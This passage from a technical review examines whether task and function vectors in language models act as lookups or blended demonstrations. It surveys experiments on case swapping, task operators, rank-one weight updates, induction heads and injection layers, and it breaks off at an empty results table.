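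Across the first eight rows, vectors averaged 0.85 on single directions and 0.42, about half as much, on the two-way tasks. A model's score would fall by half if it picked a direction at random for each query, or if it always used the same direction. The averages don't show which happened, but either would mean that the model can still map in both directions and fails to choose the right one for each query.

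Dong and colleagues explain the last two rows with their proof. Copying is the case $y = x$, and they treat antonyms as $y = -x$. The explanation for antonyms is doubtful because opposites such as "hot" and "cold" occur in similar sentences, and language models tend to give them similar vectors. A simpler explanation is that neither task requires the model to choose a direction. The instruction "give the opposite" works for both "hot" and "cold", whereas "change to upper case" is wrong for half of the queries in a case-swapping task.

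### Does linear attention explain a trained language model?

It counts in the theory's favour that it led Dong and colleagues to a failure that earlier work on task vectors had missed. They also looked for the same steps inside a language model, using saliency scores, which estimate how much each attention link affects the error. At layer 10, each output token drew mainly on its own pair. At layer 12, the final arrow drew on all the output tokens, just before layer 13, where injection worked best. When they altered one demonstration at a time, later demonstrations changed the task vector more than earlier ones, roughly as their theory predicts.

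These observations are consistent with a blended example, but a model that only identified the task would also have to gather information from all the outputs.

Taken literally, the linear theory also rules out mappings that task vectors can perform. If every output is a multiple of $y_{tv}$, a single vector can't make the model turn "a" into "A" and "b" into "B" unless the vectors for the two capitals lie on one line. Yet Llama's task vectors capitalized letters with 91% accuracy. Copying 26 letters should be impossible for the same reason. The proof makes an exception for copying, but only for one pair of vectors at a time, and a task vector has to work for every pair in the task.

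In a real model, the residual stream could supply the missing variety by carrying the query itself towards the output. But the proof no longer applies if the output is the query plus a rank-one change. In the two-dimensional example,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first matrix passes the query through unchanged, the second has rank one, and together they perform the swap. So the rank of a vector's contribution doesn't by itself explain why case swapping fails.

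Plain addition would explain the results on case better. If injection only pushes the query in an "upper case" direction, one-way tasks work and two-way tasks fail, because no single push is right for both kinds of query. But Todd and colleagues used this argument to show that addition can't produce antonyms, and vectors do produce them. So neither simple geometric explanation fits all the results in the table.

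The conjecture also implies that a vector should help about as much as one demonstration. This held in the small linear models, but in Dong and colleagues' tests of Llama 13B, the comparison varied by type of task. With a vector and no demonstrations, the model scored 85% on grammar, compared with 56% with one ordinary demonstration. The scores were 74% and 58% for translation, 69% and 70% for factual knowledge, and 51% and 45% for two-way tasks. A vector that blends ten examples may well be less ambiguous than one example chosen at random, so the vector's higher scores don't refute the conjecture. But they show that "a single demonstration" only loosely describes what a vector does in a language model.

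Some separate evidence suggests that injected vectors act fairly linearly. In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) trained vectors by gradient descent to make Llama 3.1 8B give correct answers. On film-review sentiment, they found that one fitted matrix could stand in for nearly everything the later layers did to such a vector. This result concerns how a vector's effect travels through the layers, but it doesn't show that attention compares the query with a blended input, which the rank-one argument depends on.

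### An example or an index?

Case swapping is hard to reconcile with the lookup account if that account means a vector works whenever the weights contain the necessary knowledge. Llama 7B could change case in each direction from a vector and could swap case perfectly from a prompt, so missing knowledge can't explain why a single vector failed to swap case.

On the blended-example view, a task vector is a lossy summary of the demonstrations, rather than a rule or an index. It doesn't preserve which input went with which output. This does little harm in one-way tasks such as converting letters to upper case, because any mixture of lower-case inputs and upper-case outputs still conveys the task. But when a mapping runs in both directions, the mixture of inputs looks much like the mixture of outputs, so the vector doesn't preserve the direction of the mapping.

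A defender of lookup can reply that a task vector, like an index, points to one entry at a time. Changing to upper case and changing to lower case are both common in pretraining text, but lists that alternate between them are rare, so the model may have no entry for the alternating task. A vector from a mixed prompt would then select one of the two entries, or something between them, and half of the answers would be right. When the model can see the demonstrations, it can do better by attending to those that match the query's case. This reply also accounts for copying and antonyms, since each is a single familiar task.

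I think the reply is reasonable and considerably weakens the case against lookup. But nobody has an independent list of which tasks have their own entries, so the claim that swapping has no entry rests partly on the failure it is supposed to explain.

A trained vector would be a better test than an extracted one. Yang and colleagues found that injecting a trained vector at the middle layer gave an average accuracy of 83% on seven familiar tasks, compared with 37–38% for vectors extracted by the two 2023 methods. Much of the weakness of extracted vectors therefore comes from extraction. If gradient descent could find one vector that made a model swap case reliably, the later layers would have to be able to handle both directions from a single vector, and the failure would come from averaging the prompt. The seven tasks included antonyms but not case swapping.

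### Several vectors, or a new one for each query

If one blended example is too little, several might be enough. Dong and colleagues gave Llama 13B prompts with one to four demonstrations and injected a different task vector at every arrow, each taken from a separate ten-example prompt. On two-way tasks with four demonstrations, accuracy was 67.2% without injection, 70.4% with a vector at the last arrow only, and 72.5% with vectors at all five arrows. The extra vectors added 1.3 to 2.1 points at every prompt length. These gains are small, and the prompts still contained demonstrations, so the results don't show that a few vectors can replace the prompt.

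When Yang and colleagues injected vectors at the last five positions instead of one, accuracy rose from 83% to 86% with trained vectors but fell from 38% to 18% with extracted task vectors.

Another approach is to compute a new vector for every query. *Adaptive Task Vectors for Large Language Models* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses a small language model to read the query and generate a vector for each layer of a larger, unchanged model. The small model learns from questions with correct answers. This removes the restriction to one fixed vector, but a success may now depend on a vector that carries part of the answer as well as the task. If the query is "D", for example, the small model can use what it learned in training to put the answer "d" into the vector.

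Jhingran (2026), in *Rules Amortize, Pairings Don't*, tested a version that also uses the demonstrations. A network with 2.6 million parameters receives the query's hidden state and a geometric summary of ten demonstrations, and produces a vector to add halfway up GPT-2. Jhingran trained it on eight grammatical mappings and antonyms, treating each direction as a separate task. These are some of the results for GPT-2-large, on word pairs held out from training:

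| Task | Ten demonstrations | One trained fixed vector | Vector computed for each query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present to past | 82% | 65% | 82% |
| Past to present | 18% | 62% | 89% |
| Plural to singular | 25% | 57% | 66% |
| Antonyms | 70% | 42% | 30% |

Extracted task vectors scored at most 10% on every task in GPT-2. The same method did well on mappings in a single direction in Llama 7B, so the failure in GPT-2 must have some cause other than the rank-one limit, which Jhingran connects it to. GPT-2-large also gave 70% of the held-out antonyms correctly after seeing demonstrations of other pairs, so it must have had most of those pairings in its weights. That is hard to reconcile with Jhingran's explanation that the model lacks them.

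Jhingran's controls are the most relevant results for the lookup account. Accuracy fell to 6% or less when the added network received the summary of the wrong task, and was 3% or less when it received the summary of a task left out of its training. Jhingran calls the summary "a fingerprint, not a program". The summary selects a task, as in the lookup account, but it selects among tasks on which Jhingran had trained the added network. In the test with an unseen task, the network had trained on only three others, so its training did little to encourage learning anything more general.

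### Task operators

Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, replace the vector with an operation on each attention head. A head's output is a weighted average over the tokens it attends to. Suppose it gives 70% of its attention to the demonstrations and 30% to the query's own tokens. If $u'$ is what the head would output with the demonstrations hidden, its actual output is exactly

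$$u = w\,u' + b$$

where $w = 0.3$ is the share of attention left for the query's tokens and $b$ is what the head fetched from the demonstrations. A fixed vector can supply only something like $b$. The operator also shrinks what the head was already doing, by an amount that differs from head to head.

For any one prompt this is an identity, so it must hold. The method itself relies on an approximation. Xiong and colleagues average $w$ and $b$ over 32 prompts, then apply the averages to new queries without demonstrations. They do this in every layer, and at the query and output tokens as well as the fixed parts of the prompt. The largest improvements came on reversing a sequence and removing repeated items:

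| Task and model | Eight demonstrations | Task vector | Function vector | Task operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing, Qwen3 8B | 67% | 9% | 21% | 60% |
| Reversing, Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 6% | 6% | 52% |
| Removing repeats, Qwen3 8B | 77% | 9% | 57% | 66% |
| Removing repeats, Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 2% | 2% | 28% |

Reversal is its own inverse, so it is a two-way mapping as the proof defines one. But it also needs a long answer that depends on the whole input, and Tikhonov and colleagues found that single vectors fail on such tasks anyway.

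The operator's advantage seems to depend heavily on where it acts. When Xiong and colleagues applied it only at the fixed parts of the prompt in Qwen3 4B, accuracy on reversing fell from 39% to 8%, even though the operator still rescaled each head's output for the current query. Keeping only $b$ at those positions gave 0% on every lexical and algorithmic task. That can't be a general limit of fixed vectors, because ordinary task vectors scored 92% on one of those tasks, changing words to upper case.

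Xiong and colleagues also compared their operator with the adaptive vectors of Kang and colleagues. On removing repeats with Qwen3 8B, adaptive vectors reached 61% after training on 128 examples, while the operator reached 66% with eight demonstrations and no training. Case swapping would be a harder test for the operator, because a head should fetch different information from the demonstrations for "d" than for "D", and averaging $b$ over both kinds of query would blur that difference again.

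### Rewriting the prompt as a change to the weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning without training* that a rank-one change to a transformer's weights can replace a prompt without changing the response. This may seem to conflict with the result on two-way mappings, since a model given a full prompt can swap case and a rank-one matrix cannot.

Their construction uses the point where attention passes its result to the MLP. Let $a_x$ be the attention output for query $x$ alone, and $a_x + \delta_x$ the output with the prompt in view. The MLP begins by multiplying its input by a weight matrix $W$. The aim is to find a change $\Delta_x$ such that $(W + \Delta_x)\,a_x = W(a_x + \delta_x)$, and the smallest one is

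$$\Delta_x = \frac{W\delta_x\, a_x^\top}{\lVert a_x \rVert^2}$$

Multiplying this matrix by $a_x$ gives $W\delta_x$, exactly the prompt's contribution. The matrix has rank one, but it depends on the query through both $a_x$ and $\delta_x$. It therefore differs between "a" and "A", so no single matrix has to handle both directions of the swap. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) adds that the matrix also differs between token positions and between layers.

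Dherin and colleagues confirmed the equality numerically in a ten-layer transformer, with differences of about one part in a million. They point out that it holds for any prompt and any weights, even those of an untrained network. It therefore redescribes what the model does, and can't show whether the model learned something from the prompt or retrieved something it had learned in training.

A reusable replacement for the prompt cannot depend on the query. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, work out the best fixed vector and the best fixed matrix for a set of example queries. The best vector is the average of the $\delta_x$, much like the mean-difference vectors that Nadaf used. This average can be zero for a swap. If the prompt has to map "a" to "A" and "A" to "a", the two differences are $(-1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, which cancel. The best matrix is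 a sum of rank-one terms, one for each example query, multiplied by a correction for overlap between the queries. It can treat "a" and "A" differently, so it performs the swap exactly in the two-dimensional example.

Mazzawi and colleagues tried the combination of vectors and matrices in every layer of Gemma 3 1B. Without a prompt, the altered model translated French words into English with 93% accuracy, compared with 97% for the original model with the prompt. On capital cities, the altered model scored 48% and the original 79%. The researchers also tested small dictionaries of invented pairs, which the model could not have learned in pretraining. The altered model returned the right value 100% of the time for dictionaries of four pairs and 91% of the time for dictionaries of 32, but accuracy fell sharply when they phrased the question differently from the examples used to compute the change.

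## How does a model carry a mapping that exists only in the prompt?

Given the prompt "c → 7, k → 2, m → 9, k →", a capable model answers "2", although nothing in its pretraining paired k with 2. Mazzawi and colleagues replaced prompts of this kind with changes to vectors and matrices in every layer. They computed those changes themselves, so their work doesn't show how the model handles the pairs when they are in the prompt, or whether a single vector at the final arrow ever contains them.

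The answer "2" appears in the prompt, so the model only has to recall it. If the query were "p", any model would have to guess, because a random pairing has no rule that extends to new letters. Other prompts define such a rule. For example, Wei and colleagues gave Codex lists of numbers with a hidden threshold. Recalling a pair and applying a new rule could depend on different parts of a model, and a task vector might let a model do one but not the other.

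### Matching the query and copying what came next

Recall is the better understood of the two. Induction heads, which handled new Markov chains in small transformers, can do it. In the sequence "k 2 m 9 k", an earlier head marks the "2" as coming after a "k". The induction head at the final "k" finds that mark and copies the "2". This works even for tokens that never occurred together in pretraining, because the head only compares token identities and copies the token that followed the match. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) points out that in a transformer without MLPs, any benefit from earlier text must come from attention, since the only other path to the output depends on the current token alone. *Assign and Add* (2026) finds the same two steps in a small transformer that adds numbers assigned to variables in its prompt. In the first layer, each number attends to the variable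 just before it. In the second, tokens that hold the same variable attend to one another.

The arrows in a typical prompt complicate this. In "k → 2, m → 9, k →", the current token is the final arrow, and earlier arrows precede both "2" and "9". A head that matches only the current token will attend to both numbers. To pick out "2", it must also match the letter before the arrow.

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, found signs of this difference in classification prompts with eight demonstrations. They scored each head for recognition, by how much of its output lay in the directions of the candidate labels, and for learning, by how strongly that part favoured the correct label over the others. In Llama 3 8B, the top 10% of induction heads ranked on average in about the top 20% for recognition but only around the middle for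 learning, about the same as randomly chosen heads. So typical induction heads bring in the set of possible labels but do little to choose among them. The outputs of the recognition heads also made effective task vectors, which suggests that these vectors mostly convey what kinds of answer are available.

### What happens when researchers remove the heads

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with the heads that contribute most to function vectors, across 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find induction heads, they repeated a random string of 50 tokens and measured how much each head attended to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one.

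The two kinds of head were mostly separate. In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% on both measures, and in the rest the overlap was 5–15%. (Yang, Cho and Inoue cite this work as finding a strong overlap, which isn't quite right.) But the scores were related, and function-vector heads typically ranked in the top 5–10% on the induction measure. Many of them had started out as induction heads. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000, and some heads stopped behaving as induction heads as they became function-vector heads.

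Yin and Steinhardt then disabled heads by replacing their outputs with averages over many tasks. In models above a billion parameters, disabling induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads intact hurt accuracy about as little as disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads hurt accuracy a lot, even when the top induction heads were kept intact.

Copying may still matter. Most of the 19 test tasks were familiar ones, such as capitals and translation, and the correct answer was not among the demonstrated outputs, so a head that copies from the prompt could not have supplied it. Four of the tasks required the model to track facts stated in the prompt, but the headline averages combine them with the other 15.

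Yin and Steinhardt got a different result with a second measure, how much better each model predicted the 500th token of ordinary text than the 50th. In models above 345 million parameters, disabling induction heads reduced this benefit more than disabling function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as models got larger. The results probably differ because ordinary text repeats names and phrases that a model can copy. Together, the two measures support the view that function-vector heads matter most for familiar tasks and induction heads matter most for material that the text introduces.

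### Recalling a fact and applying a rule

*In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) introduces a task that requires both abilities. The task uses finite groups, which are sets with an operation that works somewhat like adding hours on a clock. Combining two elements always gives an element of the set, and one element, the identity, leaves every other unchanged. A prompt lists facts such as "kc = f", meaning that k combined with c gives f. The letters stand for different elements in every prompt, so a model can't learn in training what k means.

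They trained a four-layer transformer on sequences of 200 such facts. When the prompt already contained the fact in question, one of the model's 32 attention heads did nearly all the copying. At the final "=", it attended to the answer in the earlier copy of the fact and raised the probability of that letter. Inserting this head's output into a prompt with nothing to copy raised the probability of the target answer by 0.91 on average, while no other head's output raised it by more than 0.08. The head copied indiscriminately, promoting both answers when the researchers added a false version of the fact with a different answer.

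That experiment moved the answer to one query between prompts. The head's output contained the letter "f" but not the rest of the table, so it would not help with a different pair of letters.

The model was also nearly perfect on queries whose answers it couldn't copy, such as "kc =" when neither "kc" nor "ck" appeared earlier. If the prompt contains "dc = c", then d is the identity, so "dp =" must give "p", even if d and p have never appeared together. The model could also eliminate answers. In a group, k combined with different elements always gives different results, so if "kb = g" is in the prompt, "kc" can't be g. The researchers estimate that spotting the identity could solve about 29% of the queries that rule out copying, and elimination another 39%.

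This ability extended to groups with eight elements that training had excluded, but it collapsed on magmas, which are sets with an operation that need not obey any laws. Without laws, the missing entries of a table can't be inferred from the known ones, just as the partner of p can't be inferred from the partners of c and k. For groups, the model had learned laws that hold for every group and applied them to a table that appeared only in the prompt.

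Something similar may happen in pretrained language models. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit* (Wessel) studied three model families on abstract rules that apply to arbitrary tokens. One such rule might be that the third item repeats the first. Copying activations from prompts with more demonstrations raised accuracy from 1% to 56% on prompts with no demonstrations, and from 17% to 88% on prompts with one. Some of the activations worked even when the two prompts had no tokens in common. Those activations must have carried something about the rule, because pairs of specific tokens would have been useless in the new prompt. But a simple rule about repetition is probably familiar from pretraining, so this result is compatible with lookup.

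### Kim's test of task type and specific pairing

Kim (2025), in *Task Schema and Binding*, tried to separate the type of task from the specific pairs inside a language model. The study covers nine models with 370 million to 13 billion parameters. Its main comparison rests on two experiments, which both take activations from one prompt and put them into another at the query's position:

| | Type of task | Specific pairing |
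|---|---|---|
| Prompt that supplies the activations | Names paired with foods | Tim paired with basketball |
| Prompt that receives them | Names paired with sports | Tim paired with tennis |
| What Kim replaced | Output of late MLPs | Whole residual stream after layer 22 |
| What counted as success | More probability on food words | "Basketball" as the top answer |
| Success rate | 100% | 62% |

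The evidence falls well short of showing what Kim calls a double dissociation, meaning that the model handles the two kinds of information by separate mechanisms. The success rates are not comparable, because shifting some probability towards food words is much easier than changing the top answer to one particular word. A double dissociation would also require evidence that each intervention leaves the other kind of information intact. Replacing the whole residual stream can't isolate the pairing, because the stream includes what the MLPs have added to it.

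Another problem with the pairing experiment is that both prompts ended with the same query, Tim. Kim moved the hidden state at layer 22 of OPT-1.3B, which has 24 layers. By then, the state probably already contained the answer "basketball", so moving it moved the answer for Tim, much as the copying head's output moved one letter in the algebra prompts. To show that the state contained a reusable mapping, Kim would have had to put it into a prompt that ended with another name and get that person's sport.

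Kim also found that models relied less on task type when they already favoured the right answer without demonstrations. Kim measured this reliance as the share of the demonstrations' effect that survived when the activations came from a different prompt of the same type, minus the share that survived when they came from a prompt of another type. Across 28 combinations of task and model, the rank correlation between reliance and prior knowledge was −0.596, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.79 to −0.28. The combinations share tasks and models, so they amount to fewer than 28 independent observations.

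From this, Kim argues that models succeed on arbitrary mappings by relying entirely on the type of task. That can't be right, because the fact that letters go with numbers doesn't determine which number goes with k. If the prompt shows four different numbers, a model relying only on the type of task would be right 25% of the time. The model also needs the pairing, so the correlation is at most evidence of what the late MLPs contribute.

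The paper is also inconsistent about how prior knowledge affects the pairing experiment. One passage gives a success rate of 83.3% when prior knowledge is high and 41.7% when it is low, and another reverses the figures. The breakdown of errors is more useful, and shows that in 8 of 11 failures the model gave an answer from a different demonstration. Kim attributes these errors to a bias towards recent examples, but the count includes wrong answers from any demonstration, whatever its position. Such errors have the right type but the wrong pairing, as one would expect if the model has encoded that the answer should be a sport but attends to the wrong person.

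Kim's distinction is plausible and agrees with the separate evidence on attention heads, but the experiments support it only weakly. A single author ran them, on models no larger than 13 billion parameters. Judging by the layer numbers, the 100% and 62% figures both seem to come from OPT-1.3B, a small model released in 2022.

### What adding up the demonstrations keeps

Function vectors might still contain the pairs. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, examined how each demonstration contributes to one. They took the function vector from a single prompt, and then a separate vector $v_i$ for each demonstration by letting the final position attend only to that demonstration and the query. The vector for the whole prompt turned out to be close to a weighted sum:

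$$v \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

The weighted sum used one fitted weight for each position in the prompt, with the same weights across many prompts. In Gemma 2 2B, the sum had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the real vector and explained at least 87.5% of its variance. Injecting the sum recovered most of the real vector's effect on accuracy.

Whether such a sum preserves the pairing depends on what is in each $v_i$. Suppose each one is just a vector for the input plus a vector for the output, $a(x_i) + b(y_i)$. With equal weights, the prompt "c → 7, k → 2" then gives exactly the same total as "c → 2, k → 7":

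$$[a(c) + b(7)] + [a(k) + b(2)] = [a(c) + b(2)] + [a(k) + b(7)]$$

The pairing is lost, as it is in Dong and colleagues' blended demonstration. Unequal weights would keep some information about the pairing, because c and 7 would share one weight and k and 2 another, but the later layers would have to compare how strongly each symbol is present to use it.

The sum would preserve the pairing if each $v_i$ contained a distinct code for the whole pair. Gemma 2 2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. If each of the 26 pairs in a random alphabet had a random unit vector of that size as its code, the dot product of the code for "c with 7" and the sum would be close to 1 if the pair was present and typically within about 0.1 of zero if it was not. So a sum of 26 codes could specify the whole alphabet, provided the later layers had learned to decode it.

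The experiments don't show which kind of code the models use, because all ten tasks are familiar mappings such as capitals, past tenses and translation. A vector can work on those by identifying the task, without storing the input-output pairs.

The heads' distribution of attention gives a better clue. Some prompts mixed clear examples of the past tense, such as "make → made", with ambiguous ones, such as "let → let". When three of the ten demonstrations were clear, those three received 61% of the attention in the normal model. They received 32%, about an equal share, when the researchers kept the demonstrations from influencing one another. The function-vector heads evidently favour examples that reveal the task, whereas a head that recalls a pair has to favour the example that matches the query. Favouring the clearest examples doesn't help with a random pairing, because each example is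 informative only about itself.

Wang and colleagues also propose a theoretical model in which the function vector doesn't depend on the query. This was only roughly true in their experiments, where changing the query affected the vector's quality on some tasks, especially capitalisation. To the extent that it holds, the vector would have to contain every pair in a random mapping to be useful, while attention to the prompt only has to retrieve one.

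A fixed vector loses accuracy even without that requirement. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) compares adding a fixed vector with adding one that a linear map computes from the query's hidden state. Accuracy was 55.7% with the fixed vector and 75.2% with the linear map.

### Information that a model holds but can't use

A model may also represent something it learned from the prompt without being able to apply it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) assigned unrelated words to the squares of a grid and gave models the words visited on a long random walk between neighbouring squares. As the walk went on, the hidden states for neighbouring words generally moved closer together, until their arrangement resembled the grid. The grid's layout existed only in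 the prompt, so the models had formed a new representation from it.

The researchers then added examples of a rule, such as "give the word two squares below", and asked about a word that was not in the examples. Three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B scored about 40% at best on a four-by-four grid. That is well above chance for a two-square rule, but it is weak evidence that a model learned a one-square rule, since it could score 33% by naming any neighbour it had seen in the walk. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some of the models scored over 75%, so the rule itself was not the main difficulty.

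Even continuing the walk depended on the format. The models reliably named a valid next word straight after the walk, but struggled when the walk was in a user's message and a few formatting tokens came before the answer. Their hidden states represented the grid equally well in both cases. Induction heads would produce this pattern. Straight after the walk, the current token is the last word visited, so a head can find an earlier visit to that word and copy the word that followed. After a formatting token, the head has no earlier visit to match. Lepori and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

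GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which can reason in writing before they answer, did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Newer models may do better. The open models' hidden states are more relevant here because they show that finding information in a vector doesn't establish that the model can use it.

### Looking for a vector that holds a random pairing

Kim came close to a direct test by moving activations between prompts that paired letters with numbers. In OPT-1.3B, activations from another letter-to-number prompt raised the measured probability by 66 points, compared with less than one point for activations from a different type of task. But Kim measured the total probability of a category of words, so the moved activations could succeed by making the model answer with any number, even the wrong one.

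Another of Kim's results suggests that this is what happened. For the same model and task, the effect specific to task type was 520% of the effect of the demonstrations. Since a probability can't change by more than 100 percentage points, the demonstrations can't have raised the probability by more than about 19. The patch was far better than the examples at making the model output a number, but this doesn't indicate that the number was right.

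A proper test would need a model that reliably recalls ten random letter-digit pairs from a prompt. Researchers could extract a task vector from that prompt with a dummy query, inject it while the model processes each letter without the example pairs, and count only exact answers. A vector that conveyed only the set of digits, or always produced the same digit, would score about 10%. Researchers should also extract a second vector from a prompt that pairs the same letters and digits differently. Swapping the two vectors should change the answers to match the new pairs if the vectors carry the pairs, but should make no difference if they carry only the type of task.

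It would be unsurprising if task vectors failed on a random pairing. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, function vectors had limited scope on tasks that combined independent subtasks, and a random pairing resembles an extreme case of such a task because each pair is independent of the others. Language models can also use attention to retrieve each pair from the prompt, so they have little need to compress the pairs into one vector. If the same method worked on familiar tasks, a failure here would support the lookup account, but it would not show that the model had learned nothing from the prompt.

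Recalling a pair printed in the prompt counts as task learning under the definition that Pan and colleagues use, though one could object that it is only reading. A stricter definition might require the model to handle inputs that the prompt doesn't show. The algebra model meets that standard too, although it was trained on many other groups. The lookup account could therefore be true of extracted vectors but false of in-context learning as a whole.

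## Why does a vector work only when added at certain layers?

A function vector for antonyms makes GPT-J give opposites when added at layer 9, but does almost nothing when added near the top of the model. Only the layers above the point where a vector is added can respond to it, so the depth at which it stops working roughly indicates where the model uses it. Researchers on both sides of the lookup question have cited this pattern.

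### How accuracy changes with the layer

Hendel and colleagues replaced the hidden state at the final arrow, trying every layer and averaging the accuracy over their tasks. In each model, accuracy rose to one peak at an intermediate layer and then fell. They report that the peak came at a similar layer regardless of model size, although the three LLaMA models have 32, 40 and 60 layers.

Todd and colleagues, who add a function vector to the hidden state, found the largest effects in the early and middle layers, followed by a sharp fall to nearly zero:

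| Model | Layers | Usual injection layer | Where the effect falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 28 | 9 (32% of the way up) | about two-thirds of the way up |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 14 (35%) | around layers 20–25 (50–63%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 80 | 26 (33%) | after layer 48 (60%) |

The vectors had the strongest effects in the largest models, where those effects also fell most steeply at later layers. Wang and colleagues, who split function vectors into contributions from single demonstrations, describe the same pattern, with a peak about a third of the way through the layers. But in Gemma 2 2B they searched only layers 0 to 9 of 26, so their work adds little independent evidence about the later fall.

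The two methods differ in the early layers, probably because Hendel and colleagues extract and inject at the same layer. If that layer is too early, the model hasn't finished processing the demonstrations, and the copied state contains little about the task. A function vector is already complete when injected, so it can work well even in early layers. The rise in the first curve therefore shows where the model forms a task vector, and the fall in both curves is more relevant to how the model uses it.

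A function vector also combines the outputs of heads from different layers. One of the ten heads that Todd and colleagues chose in GPT-J is in layer 24, well above the point where the whole vector stops working. They found that adding each head's average output at its own layer worked about as well, on average, as adding the sum at one layer. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports a clearer benefit from keeping the outputs separate, with an average score of 0.570 compared with 0.442 for the summed vector. The exact layer may therefore matter more for some components than the curves for whole vectors suggest.

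### What the late fall implies

Suppose a researcher adds a vector $v$ after layer $\ell$ of a model with $L$ layers. Leaving aside the final rescaling, the last hidden state changes by

$$\Delta h_L = v + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} \Delta\Big(m_k + \sum_j a_{kj}\Big)$$

The first term is the vector itself, which the residual stream carries to the output from any layer. The sum is all the changes the vector causes in the outputs of later MLPs and attention heads. If the first term produced the effect, the vector would work just as well when added at the last layer. Todd and colleagues find that it works less well at late layers, and infer that it instead triggers nonlinear computation in the layers after it.

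This inference is reasonable, but a late injection might fail for other reasons. Hidden states tend to grow in magnitude as more layers add to them, so a vector of fixed length becomes a smaller part of the input to later components. That would probably cause a gradual decline, though, and the decline in large models is abrupt.

The method of Hendel and colleagues has a different problem. When they copy a late hidden state from a prompt ending in "plum →", it may already contain an answer for "plum". Injecting it into a prompt with another query would then transfer the wrong answer, much as Kim's replacement near the top of OPT-1.3B transferred one person's sport. Accuracy could therefore fall at late layers even if the remaining layers could still perform the task. Function vectors are less prone to this problem because they average over many different queries. The results of Todd and colleagues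 are therefore better evidence that the task depends on computation in later layers.

### MLP layers as memories

If the weights store mappings, a natural place to look for them is the MLPs. Merullo and colleagues, whose experiments come next, cite a description of these layers as key-value memories by Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. The output of an MLP with hidden state $h$ as its input is roughly

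$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_i f(k_i \cdot h)\, u_i$$

Training fixes a list of keys $k_i$ and values $u_i$. The layer compares the hidden state with each key, and the function $f$ reduces weak matches to almost zero. The layer then adds up the values, weighting each by how strongly its key matches.

For example, suppose one key matches the combination of "France" and "capital city", and its value favours "Paris". Each half of the combination contributes 1 to the dot product, and $f$ returns the amount by which the dot product exceeds 1.5. If the hidden state contains only "France" or only "capital city", the dot product is 1 and the memory returns nothing. If it contains both, the dot product is 2 and the layer adds "Paris" at a strength of 0.5.

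If task vectors only look up known mappings, an injected vector supplies the "capital city" half of the key and the query supplies the other half, so the same vector can produce Paris for France and Tokyo for Japan. The vector must be added before the MLP that contains the relevant keys, which would explain why adding it later has no effect.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found that a key step in producing capital cities, upper-cased words and past tenses was an MLP adding a vector to the hidden state, typically about two-thirds of the way up. They studied models ranging from 124 million to 176 billion parameters. Adding the same vector takes Poland to Warsaw and China to Beijing. So the MLP can return one vector that means roughly "capital of" rather than a separate one for each city, while the link between Poland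 and Warsaw lies in how the model represents the two names. Bu and colleagues assumed this kind of arrangement in their proof.

Merullo and colleagues claim this mechanism only for recall tasks, which draw on what the model learned in pretraining. When they removed the later MLPs, performance fell much more on these tasks than on tasks whose answer is already in the prompt. This supports the idea that later MLPs contribute knowledge from pretraining, but the test used ordinary prompts with no injected vector. Merullo and colleagues also define recall broadly, counting upper-casing and past tenses because the prompt doesn't contain the answer, even though both largely follow rules.

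Todd and colleagues contrast these shifts with function vectors, because the shifts work best in late layers and do little in early ones. But the two could be successive stages of one process. A function vector added a third of the way through the layers might cause a later MLP to add the "capital of" shift, and the last layers would then turn the result into a word. This would fit the finding that function vectors stop working at about the depth where Merullo and colleagues found the shift. But neither team traced an injected vector to such a shift, and antonyms would need another mechanism, because addition alone can't produce them.

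### Does the vector just favour certain words?

A vector for capital cities may simply raise the probability of city names in general, while the query determines which city the model names. One way to check is the logit lens, which passes an intermediate hidden state through the model's own output layer to see which words score highest. Todd and colleagues applied it to their function vectors. In GPT-J, the capitals vector gave high scores to "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", and the past-tense vector to "received" and "changed". The antonym vector gave "lesser", "counterpart" and "negate", which suggest opposition but aren't answers to any particular query. The French-translation vector gave mostly nonsense.

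Hendel and colleagues found some words that described the task, such as "translate" for French to English and "preceding" for the previous letter, although neither word was in the prompts. These words came from LLaMA 13B and were mixed with many irrelevant ones. In Pythia 12B, the vector for capital cities produced mainly "the", "in", "a" and single letters, so the readable examples may make task vectors seem easier to interpret than they are.

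To see whether the favoured words were enough, Todd and colleagues built new vectors that decoded to the same words:

1. Decode the function vector into probabilities for all of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-J's vocabulary.
2. Keep either the top 100 tokens or all of them.
3. Use optimisation to find a new vector that decodes to the same probabilities.
4. Inject the new vector into prompts without demonstrations.

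| Task | Original vector | Copy matching top 100 tokens | Copy matching all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
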